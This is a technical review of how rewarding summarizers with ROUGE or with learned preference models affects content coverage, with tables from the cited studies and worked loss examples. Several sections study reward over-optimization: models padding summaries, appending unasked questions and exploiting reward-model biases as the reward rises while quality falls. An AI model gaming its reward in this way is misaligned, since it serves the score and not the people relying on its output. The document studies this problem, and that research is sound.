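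*Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) kept the mixed loss and its weight but added a separate language model and a second reward for phrases that don't occur in the article. The new system scored 37.52 on ROUGE-L, against 36.38 for See and colleagues' supervised summarizer. Raters found the two about equally relevant but rated the new system less readable, at 6.35 against 6.76.

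### Did coverage fall?

The relevance question is close to a rating of coverage, and the ROUGE-only model lost 0.82 points on it. But the raters saw visibly broken text next to fluent alternatives, and they gave one overall number without checking a list of facts. They may have marked down the content because the writing was bad.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, reanalyzed the original ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a reader can't learn a fact from a sentence that breaks off before stating it, but it doesn't show how much comes from raters' general dislike of the text. Across the three models' summaries, ROUGE-L correlated at only 0.18 with relevance, so it was a weak guide to which summaries the raters thought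 captured the important content.

Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different summarizer. They used ROUGE-L as the reward, again in a mixed loss, and had three English speakers rate summaries of 50 articles.

| Measure | Before ROUGE training | After |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 42.24 | 45.62 |
| ROUGE-2 | 17.78 | 16.30 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.44 | 41.60 |
| Question-answering score | 14.91 | 13.64 |
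| Readability (1–10) | 7.07 | 2.14 |
| Relevance (1–10) | 5.82 | 5.48 |

The summaries typically started sensibly and became meaningless as they got longer. ROUGE-2 fell while the rewarded score rose, a useful warning sign that is easy to check.

Readability fell by almost five points, but relevance fell by only a third of a point. If bad writing had simply lowered the relevance rating too, we would expect a much bigger drop in relevance. The raters seem to have given the summaries credit for their openings, where news summaries usually put the main facts. This makes a large loss of coverage less likely, at least in this replication.

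Of the measures here, the question-answering score comes closest to counting content. Software blanks out names and other entities in the article's sentences, and a question-answering model tries to fill the blanks using only the summary. The score measures how well its answers match the missing words. It fell by about 9%, but the cause is again unclear. The summaries may have contained fewer of the answers, or the model may have failed to find them in broken text. The score also gives every blank equal weight, whether or not the fact matters.

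None of these studies counted content units. Chaganty and colleagues had suitable summaries for such a count, at least from the supervised and mixed models, but they rated only language quality and left content selection to future work. Paulus and colleagues showed that ROUGE can rise by three points while readers get a clearly worse summary. Their data are consistent with a modest loss of coverage or with hardly any.

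### Rewarding only the choice of sentences

A model can write "In. And." only if it chooses every word. Some researchers used ROUGE to reward a narrower decision, so their models could not write this.

In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) use two networks, an extractor that picks sentences from the article and a rewriter that shortens and paraphrases each one. They first trained both with supervision, then froze the rewriter and trained only the extractor on ROUGE. The reward for each pick is the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten sentence against the corresponding reference sentence. The extractor can also stop, for which the reward is the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Extra sentences get zero reward. The reward therefore influences which facts the summary contains and how many sentences it has, but not how the rewriter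 phrases them.

ROUGE training raised the system's ROUGE-1 score from 38.38 to 40.04, and a final step that removes repeated phrases raised it to 40.88. Chen and Bansal then took 100 articles and asked three crowd workers per article to compare the system's summary with the one from See and colleagues' system.

| Judgment | Chen and Bansal better | See and colleagues better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
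| Relevance | 137 | 120 | 43 |
| Readability | 133 | 128 | 39 |

There is no sign of the collapse in readability, but the evidence for better content is thin. If the two systems were equal and each vote were independent, a gap of 17 votes or more would occur about 30% of the time. The workers also compared two different designs, not the same system before and after ROUGE training, so even a clear win would not have shown what the reward contributed. Some summaries also remained redundant, which a reward computed sentence by sentence can't penalize. Böhm and colleagues found redundant sentences in six of the 20 summaries they examined from a ROUGE-trained version of this system.

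*Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) gives better evidence on content. Its system, Refresh, copies whole sentences from an article and learns which to choose using the average of three ROUGE scores as its reward. The researchers wrote 71 factual questions, such as how far a plane had descended, based on the reference summaries of 20 articles. People then tried to answer the questions after reading only a system's summary. This is quite close to checking content units, since each question tests for one fact from the reference.

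Readers of Refresh's summaries answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for the article's opening sentences and 29% for See and colleagues' system. The three had almost identical ROUGE-1 scores of 40.0, 39.6 and 39.5. Length accounts for some of the advantage over See and colleagues, whose summaries averaged 62 words, but the opening sentences averaged 106 words and still did poorly. Narayan and colleagues didn't give readers summaries from a supervised version of Refresh, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward either, but it shows that a summarizer trained on ROUGE can cover the reference's facts well.

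*SummEval* (2020) allows a comparison of several of these designs. Three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 5 for qualities including relevance and coherence. Relevance means including the important information and leaving out the rest, and coherence means that the sentences build on one another.

| System | Use of ROUGE as a reward | ROUGE-1 | Relevance | Coherence |
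|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | None | 39.9 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| See and colleagues | None | 39.2 | 3.55 | 3.29 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | Every word, plus a novelty reward | 39.9 | 3.15 | 2.28 |
| ROUGESal | Every word, plus rewards for key phrases and for entailment | 40.2 | 3.83 | 3.44 |
| Chen and Bansal | Choice of sentences | 40.6 | 3.52 | 2.38 |
| BanditSum | Choice of sentences | 41.4 | 3.81 | 3.28 |

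The experts rated Kryściński and colleagues' system, the most similar to Paulus's, lowest of all the systems on relevance and coherence. But ROUGESal, which also used ROUGE to reward every word, scored higher than See and colleagues' system on both. This may be because it also used two other rewards, or because its training stopped sooner. Chen and Bansal's system matched See and colleagues' on relevance but scored much lower on coherence, perhaps because it rewrites each sentence without access to the others.

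BanditSum had the highest ROUGE-1 score in the table, yet the experts found the article's first three sentences more relevant than its summaries. A model trained only to select sentences keeps them intact, but it still learns to pick the ones that share words with a single reference. Testing whether that improves coverage would require training the same summarizer with and without the ROUGE reward and counting the content units in both sets of summaries.

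## Training on rewards learned from human judgments

Researchers can ask people which summaries are better and train a reward model to predict their answers, instead of rewarding shared words. People notice broken sentences and reversed facts, so it should be harder to raise such a reward with the fragments that ROUGE training produced. But people also respond to accuracy, style and length, and a reward model combines all of these with coverage in a single number.

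### From choices to a reward

Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Their reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, for a post $x$ and a summary $y$. The difference between two summaries' numbers gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

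If the labeler chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

One of their hard cases is a post by a woman who is about to shop for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. Summary B mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate because the woman never expresses doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

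Suppose the reward model gives A 0.9 and B 0.4. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.62. If the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 0.97, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. With all seven votes in the data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 4/7, a gap of 0.29.

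A vote for A favors broader coverage over accuracy, but the vote doesn't record that reason. The reward model receives only the two texts and the winner, so it has to learn from thousands of other pairs what the winners have in common. The labelers' instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Coverage falls mostly under essence and purpose, and the instructions gave no fixed rule for weighing it against the other qualities.

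### The penalty for drifting

The summarizer then trains on the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the supervised model it started as:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the summarizer in training writes summary $y$, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the supervised model's probability for the same summary, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the summarizer's own output, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

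Suppose a summary has a log-probability of −30 under the summarizer and −44 under the supervised model. The log ratio is 14. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 for their final models, which makes the penalty 0.7, so a reward of 2.0 would count as 1.3. A log ratio of 14 is realistic, since their larger final model had a KL divergence of 14 and the smaller one 18. When two summaries' rewards differ by 0.7, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 67% of the time.

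The penalty limits drift and also encourages the summarizer to keep some variety in its output. It does not depend directly on coverage, so it applies at the same rate whether the summarizer starts to include more of the important facts or starts to pad.

### A reward fitted to 2,500 ratings

Böhm and colleagues learned a reward for CNN/Daily Mail from ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected. The ratings covered 500 articles with five summaries each: the reference, two from See and colleagues' systems, and two from Paulus and colleagues' supervised and mixed-loss models. Böhm and colleagues averaged five crowd workers' ratings of each summary's overall quality, then trained the reward on the ten possible pairs of summaries per article, with the same loss as above. In their best version, the language model BERT turns the article and the summary into lists of numbers, and a small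 network computes the reward from them.

The table compares the learned reward with existing metrics on articles that were not used to train the reward. A summary counts as good if its average rating is at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it is among the top two for its article. Precision is the share of summaries selected using a metric that are good, and recall is the share of good summaries that are selected.

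| Score | Needs a reference? | Summary-level correlation (Spearman) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| InferSent similarity (highest correlation of the existing metrics) | Yes | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Learned reward | No | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

This is a large improvement, although 44% of the learned reward's picks were still not good. But the ratings it predicts had little to do with coverage, since the workers rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality, but not content selection. The learned reward may mostly measure how well a summary is written. Böhm and colleagues also tried a design that measures informativeness by the similarity between the summary's sentences and the article's, and subtracts points for repetition. Its best correlation with the ratings was only 0.40. This could be because the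 ratings depended mainly on something other than informativeness, or because the design measured informativeness crudely.

They then retrained Chen and Bansal's summarizer, which picks sentences and rewrites them, with the learned reward instead of ROUGE. The reward for each pick was how much the added sentence changed the learned score. As before, training affected only the choice of sentences. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

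| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average rating | Higher-rated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles |
| Learned | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles |

ROUGE fell while the ratings rose, the reverse of what Paulus and colleagues saw. The two versions differed in little besides the reward. The researchers also made the new one stop adding sentences once a summary reached 1.2 times the reference's length, but the original's summaries were already about that long. The 0.45-point gain in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.006) despite the small sample. But each rating combined informativeness, conciseness, grammar and faithfulness, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better coverage. Some of it came from less repetition, as the number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two. In a related test,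 redundant summaries scored about 0.5 points lower than the others from the same system. If repetition lowered ratings as much here, four fewer redundant summaries would explain only about 0.1 points of the gain.

That related test asked five people to consider only informativeness and conciseness, which is closer to coverage. It compared three systems that copy sentences, on 30 articles. The system using the learned reward averaged 2.52, Refresh averaged 2.27 and a copying version of Chen and Bansal's system averaged 1.66. The top system's summaries were similar in length to the others', at 86 tokens against 83 and 95. However, its lead can't be credited to the learned reward alone, because the researchers also gave it a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, where news writers put the main facts, and trained it with a different method from the others.

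### Preference training on Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 64,832 comparisons. They gave labelers feedback, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the least reliable. Before comparing two summaries, and without seeing the post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. On a test set, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

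The summarizers had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Each started as a supervised model and was then trained against a reward model of the same size. This second stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Labelers gave a perfect 7 for overall quality to 45% of its summaries, 20% of its supervised counterpart's, and 23% of the posters'.

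Labelers also rated coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately. For coverage, they answered the question "how well does the summary cover the important information in the post?" The models trained on preferences beat the supervised ones on all four ratings, and coverage improved most. This is the most direct evidence so far that a higher reward can mean better coverage.

Labelers rated coverage by impression on a 7-point scale, without first listing the important facts. We therefore can't tell from a rating of 5 which facts are missing, and two labelers who both gave a 5 may have been thinking of different omissions. The ratings may also influence one another. Across models, average coverage closely followed average overall quality, perhaps because labelers care a great deal about coverage, or perhaps because a summary they liked seemed more complete. Coherence was high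 for every model, so visible flaws in the text did not complicate these ratings as they did the relevance ratings of Paulus and colleagues' summaries.

The researchers also checked how often various scores match a labeler's judgment when comparing two summaries that the same model wrote of one post. Training depends on this kind of comparison.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeler | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary wins |
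|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion | 69% | 71% | 58% | 54% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Preference-trained, 6.7 billion | 60% | 62% | 50% | 56% |

On pairs of the best model's summaries, ROUGE predicted which one labelers preferred no better than chance, and choosing the longer summary was more accurate. The reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other. But labelers agreed less often on these pairs, so the reward model's accuracy fell as the differences between summaries became harder to see.

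### Longer summaries

Some of the gain comes from length. To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries a labeler will prefer, based on which systems wrote them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, the estimated preference for their models' summaries over the posters' fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model.

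The correction for length can be too harsh or too lenient. Within the 48-token limit, a 45-token summary that reports one more important fact than a 30-token summary has better coverage, but the correction removes some of the credit for it. The researchers also corrected only the preferences, so the coverage ratings still include any advantage that length gave.

The reward model favored length more than people did. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. A summarizer trained on this reward would therefore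 sometimes keep unnecessary words.

Other tests of the reward model had mixed results. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, as in "the chief executive fired the company", the model scored the correct version higher about 97% of the time. But it scored the posters' own summaries above three random sentences from the post only 60% of the time. The random sentences may have been longer or contained useful details, but a reward that tracked coverage closely should probably have done better.

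The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, while the larger one did so only about a quarter of the time. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where many posters do want advice and a summary that leaves out the request has poorer coverage. The smaller model had apparently learned to reward the question even when the post didn't ask for advice.

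### Over-optimization

To see what too much training would do, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with progressively weaker drift penalties. Labelers then compared the results with the posters' summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training, people's preference fell further below what the reward model predicted, until higher rewards went with worse summaries. One of these models reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. Paulus and colleagues had already encountered this over-optimization with ROUGE.

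*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a reward that is accurate at first and harmful later. A model can write three outputs, which we can think of as a good summary, a mediocre one and a poor one with some feature the reward model overvalues. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The poor summary has the highest reward, but the model initially writes it only 2% of the time and the others 49% each. Over the model's initial output, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88.

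We can add the drift penalty to this example. For a given $\beta$, the best trade-off between reward and drift gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. (The rewards here are on a smaller scale than Stiennon and colleagues', so the values of $\beta$ aren't comparable.)

| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
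| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces mediocre summaries with good ones, and quality rises. Once the mediocre summaries are gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace good summaries with poor ones that score higher. The reward rises throughout, so someone watching only the reward would not notice that quality had begun to fall.

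*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the same problem as a change in the data. The reward model learns from pairs that the supervised model wrote, so errors on text that the supervised model rarely writes add almost nothing to its training loss. Such text becomes common as the summarizer changes. Collecting more of the original comparisons won't necessarily help, because a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly will favor accuracy on the old summaries over accuracy on the new ones, even with unlimited data.

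Their remedy is to retrain the reward model while the summarizer trains, using the same comparisons but weighting them differently. If the current summarizer is three times as likely as the supervised model to write one summary in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, that pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. This needs no new labels, and it produced better results than standard PPO on the Reddit data. But it can only reweight text that people have already judged, so if a new kind of padding appears in none of the pairs, there are no examples of it to weight more heavily.

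The alternative is to collect new judgments as the summarizer changes. Stiennon and colleagues did some of this. About 8,300 of the comparisons used to train their final reward model were between summaries from two models they had trained against the previous reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimization but helps less each time.

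Later researchers studied the curve without paying for human labels at every point. In a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges, and language models were trained against other reward models fitted to its judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. If that pattern holds, most of the benefit comes from the first few units of divergence. Going from 1 to 4 doubles the gain, but doubling it again means going to 16, by which point the decline may have begun.

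An imperfect reward doesn't always lead to this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every output. This reward still ranks all outputs correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor something the summarizer can produce more of. Length is one example, because any summarizer can write more words until it reaches the limit.

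### Picking the best of many summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also compared ROUGE with reward models using best-of-N selection, which requires no further training. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, and the one with the highest score becomes the output. A larger N means stronger optimization. The KL divergence from the supervised model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest N they tried.

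The researchers used the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and had people compare the selected summaries with the posters' own. Selection by ROUGE reached its best result with fewer candidates per post than selection by any of the three reward models, and that result was substantially worse, even though ROUGE used the poster's summary and the reward models used only the post.

Every candidate came from the same supervised model, which had never trained on ROUGE and wrote mostly coherent summaries, yet ROUGE didn't identify the ones people liked. This strengthens the case against ROUGE, because people weren't reacting to broken text, as they may have been in Paulus and colleagues' experiment.

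The reward models' success over this range is limited evidence of their reliability, because a KL divergence of 6.6 is well below those of the final PPO models. The researchers found that best-of-N and PPO summaries with the same average reward were about equally good, although PPO reached that reward at a higher KL divergence. Best-of-N is therefore a way to compare scores with little compute, but it optimized against the reward models much less than the heaviest PPO training did.

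### Labels from language models

Human comparisons are expensive, and a language model can make them instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM 2 to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of two summaries, explain which was better and then choose. Because the order of the summaries affected the choice, they asked once in each order and averaged the probabilities PaLM 2 gave each summary. They then trained the reward model to predict these averages, so if the average was 0.6 to 0.4, it learned to predict a 60% preference instead of a certain win.

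With the best prompt, the largest PaLM 2 labeler matched people's choices on 78% of pairs where the human labeler was confident, and the smallest matched 63%. People preferred the summarizer trained on AI labels to its supervised starting point 71% of the time, compared with 73% for one trained on human labels, and they had no preference between the two. Both wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but their advantage over it remained after a correction for length. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

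Lee and colleagues' study is one of the few to look at coverage separately. People ranked the two trained models' summaries of 70 posts on accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote which, and the differences were not significant. Liu and colleagues' power simulations suggest that a test with so few posts could easily miss a moderate difference in coverage. The test also didn't include the supervised model, so it can't show whether either kind of training improved coverage. Lee and colleagues noticed that several summaries from the AI-labeled model ended with "How do I get over this?" although the posters hadn't asked anything like that. The small reward model in the 2020 experiments similarly favored summaries that ended with questions.

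Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with direct ratings from the labeler, which scored each summary from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler assigns to each. If it assigns 0.2 to a 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the average is 7.1, which the researchers then rescale. People preferred the summarizer trained this way to the supervised model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for one trained with a reward model based on the same small labeler's choices. A general-purpose judge doesn't depend on examples from the starting model, so it avoids the problem that Ackermann and colleagues describe, but a summarizer can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

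*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* uses direct ratings of this kind with more recent models. The prompt reuses the coverage question from 2020 and asks for one overall score from 1 to 10. The labeler, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, agreed with human preferences on 75% of the Reddit pairs tested. The paper's training method measures drift partly from the starting model and partly from the current version of the summarizer, which lets the summarizer move further over time.

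| Models (summarizer, labeler, final judge) | PPO | GRPO | The new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, GPT-4-Turbo | 73% | 83% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.1 | 61% | 68% | 80% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred each method's Reddit summaries to the starting model's. GRPO is an algorithm that compares each output with others for the same prompt. The new method won in both settings, but its margin depended heavily on the models involved. A 98% win rate according to GPT-4-Turbo does not show that nearly every summary covers more of its post, because the labeler and the judge are both language models that may favor the same superficial features, and neither scored coverage separately. In a test on dialogues, when the researchers completely removed the pull toward the starting model, the responses became needlessly long, and 8% never reached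 a proper end.

### Coverage as optimization increases

The labeler combines its judgments of coverage and other qualities into one score, so the reward doesn't measure coverage itself, even when the prompt asks about it. A summary that omits a fact but reads better may score higher than one that includes it.

We also don't know how coverage changes as a summarizer approaches over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues plotted only overall preference against the strength of optimization, both for PPO and for best-of-N, and rated coverage only for selected models. Lee and colleagues compared finished models. The results of the 2026 experiments show how rewards and win rates changed during training, but not how coverage did. Coverage could peak before preference does, if the summarizer starts to drop facts to make the text read better, or it could keep rising after preference has started to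 fall, if the summarizer includes so many facts that the text is unpleasant to read. Asking labelers the 2020 coverage question about every model along the curve would have given a first answer.

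## How ROUGE-tuned and preference-tuned summarizers score on content units

Researchers who trained summarizers on ROUGE or human preferences mostly judged the results by ratings. The ACU dataset RoSE can be used to score such summarizers on content units. It includes summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail test articles from 12 systems, several of which use ROUGE in training. For 100 of the articles, Liu and colleagues also counted ACUs in summaries by a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings.

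### Learning to rank summaries by ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues rewarded the text their model sampled. BRIO, SimCLS and MatchSum instead learn to rank a fixed set of complete summaries by ROUGE score.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, started from the language model BART after ordinary supervised training on CNN/Daily Mail. BART writes several candidate summaries of each training article, and software sorts them by ROUGE against the reference. Let $S_1, S_2, \dots$ be the candidates from highest to lowest ROUGE, and let $f(S)$ be the model's log-probability for a candidate, adjusted for length. The ranking loss is

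$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big).$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better candidate's $f$ value is already higher by at least $(j-i)\lambda$. Suppose three candidates, ordered from highest ROUGE to lowest, have $f$ values of −0.52, −0.50 and −0.60, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The second candidate's value is 0.02 higher than the first's, so that pair adds 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The other two pairs add nothing. Training therefore makes the first candidate more probable relative to the second, equally whether their ROUGE scores differ by one point or by ten.

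A model trained only on the ranking loss can still score summaries but loses the ability to write them, so the researchers added the usual supervised loss. When they weighted the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the supervised loss, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 47.78. At a weight of 1,000, it was 46.83.

All the candidates are summaries to which BART assigns high probability, so most are fluent. The model can't be rewarded for a string of fragments it found by chance, which is probably why BRIO didn't produce the broken text seen in the earlier experiments.

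SimCLS leaves BART unchanged. A second network, RoBERTa, learns to rank BART's candidate summaries in ROUGE order, and the top-ranked one becomes the output. The candidates' ROUGE scores vary widely. Using the reference to pick the best candidate every time would give an average ROUGE-1 score of 53.99, and picking the worst would give 33.48.

MatchSum builds candidate extractive summaries from combinations of the article's sentences and learns to rank candidates with higher ROUGE scores above those with lower ones. A variant called BRIO-Ext uses BRIO's scorer to choose among MatchSum's candidates.

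### ACU scores after ROUGE training

These are the RoSE results for the five systems, with all scores multiplied by 100. The normalized score penalizes summaries longer than the reference.

| System | ROUGE-1 F1 | ACU | Normalized ACU | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (no ROUGE training) | 44.04 | 38.83 | 32.34 | 71.0 |
| SimCLS | 46.46 | 40.47 | 36.01 | 62.9 |
| BRIO | 47.83 | 44.03 | 37.20 | 69.6 |
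| MatchSum | 43.84 | 42.50 | 33.69 | 75.0 |
| BRIO-Ext | 44.44 | 41.72 | 33.58 | 73.7 |

BRIO has the highest normalized score of all 12 systems. It leads BART by 5.2 points, which at about 11 ACUs per reference is roughly one more fact for every two articles, in slightly shorter summaries. This lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because even if the difference between the two systems' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across articles, the average over 500 articles would have a standard error of only 1.3 points.

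SimCLS gives the cleaner comparison because BART also generated its summaries, and ROUGE training affected only which ones were chosen. The chosen summaries were eight words shorter and covered at least as much of the reference's content. Their plain ACU score was 1.6 points higher, though that difference could be chance.

The dataset has no version of MatchSum without ROUGE training, so MatchSum's score can't be used to measure what the training contributed. BRIO-Ext chose from the same candidates as MatchSum and scored 0.6 points higher on ROUGE-1 but 0.8 points lower on ACU. Both differences are small, but a higher ROUGE-1 score does not guarantee a higher ACU score.

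A summarizer can also get a high ACU score without ROUGE training. CTRLSum, which guides a summarizer with keywords, had the highest unnormalized ACU score, 44.58, and a normalized score of 36.13.

The gain was smaller on XSum, where BRIO starts from another language model, PEGASUS. ROUGE-1 rose from 46.84 to 48.73 and the ACU score from 24.83 to 26.34. An XSum reference has fewer than five ACUs, so the ACU gain is about one more fact for every 14 articles and could easily be chance. FROST, which plans the names a summary will mention before writing it, had a lower ROUGE-1 score (47.83) than BRIO but a higher ACU score (27.93).

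Some of BRIO's improvement on CNN/Daily Mail came from omitting the phrase "click here", which a few hundred of the references contain as leftover text from the news sites. BART used the phrase in 96 of its test summaries, and BRIO never did. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, BART's summary of a youth cup final ends with a link to the players' ratings and never gives the final score. BRIO's summary opens with Chelsea's 3–1 win over Manchester City. It also calls Chelsea the home side at Manchester City's ground, an error that an ACU count would not penalize.

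### A check that shares its reference with the reward

One objection is that ROUGE and the ACUs come from the same reference, so a system trained to resemble references has an advantage on both. The rankings of all 12 systems by ROUGE-1 and by normalized ACU score do agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The ACU count is still independent of ROUGE in one important respect, because scrambled fragments like those about Jenson Button would earn little or no credit. The count therefore shows that BRIO did not merely learn to use more of the reference's words.

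BRIO may have learned the habits of the people who write highlights for CNN and the *Daily Mail*. It wasn't trained on the test references, but they come from the same two news sites as its training references. If the sites' editors tend to include a player's nationality or a manager's quote, a summarizer can raise both ROUGE and content-unit scores by including those details, whether or not readers care.

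Liu and colleagues also trained a second version of BRIO on BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. Its ROUGE-1 score was 47.53, nearly as high as that of the version trained on ROUGE. They concluded that BRIO's gains don't come from exploiting the weaknesses of a single metric. But BERTScore also measures similarity to the reference summary, so this test can't detect a weakness that both metrics share.

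BRIO shows no gain over BART when workers rate summaries without using the reference. On 100 of the RoSE articles, workers read the article and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary captured its key points. BART averaged 3.52 and BRIO 3.49. When workers instead rated similarity to the reference, BRIO led by 3.07 to 2.93. The first result is only weak evidence against better coverage by BRIO, because agreement between workers was very low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22) and longer summaries strongly tended to get higher ratings.

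A separate human count supports the ACU result. Zhang and colleagues checked question-answer pairs for 50 of the articles, and BRIO's summaries expressed 56% of the pairs, while BART's expressed 51%. This count used the same references again, but its workers and units were different from RoSE's, so BRIO's lead doesn't depend on how the RoSE team divided the references. That independence matters a little more than usual because three of BRIO's four creators also worked on RoSE, where the researchers wrote the ACUs themselves.

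ROUGE training of this kind seems to have improved coverage of what the highlights contain, but it is unclear whether it also improved coverage of what matters in the articles.

### Reinforcement learning on ROUGE

BRIO's training is not reinforcement learning, so its results may not carry over to systems that learn from a ROUGE reward on their own output. Bhandari and colleagues collected human content counts for four such systems: BanditSum, Refresh, Chen and Bansal's summarizer, and the two-stage abstractive system twoStageRL. They report how well metrics agree with the counts, but not each system's average count. Even the averages would not isolate the effect of the reward, because none of the 25 systems in the study is a version of these four without ROUGE training.

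Among abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 correlated well with the human counts, even when the researchers compared only the best few. When they mixed extractive and abstractive systems, the correlation weakened among the best systems and sometimes became negative. A slightly higher ROUGE score for an extractive system than for an abstractive one is therefore poor evidence that it covers more content.

*BanditSum* (2018) compares coverage directly, but it relies on readers' impressions instead of counts. Five people made 57 comparisons between summaries from BanditSum and from SummaRuNNer, an extractive system with ordinary supervised training. They ranked the better summary in each pair 1 and the other 2. BanditSum's average rank was 1.33 for overall quality and 1.30 for avoiding repetition, but 1.54 for coverage, near the middle of the scale. Readers preferred the ROUGE-trained system's summaries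 overall but did not clearly find that they covered more.

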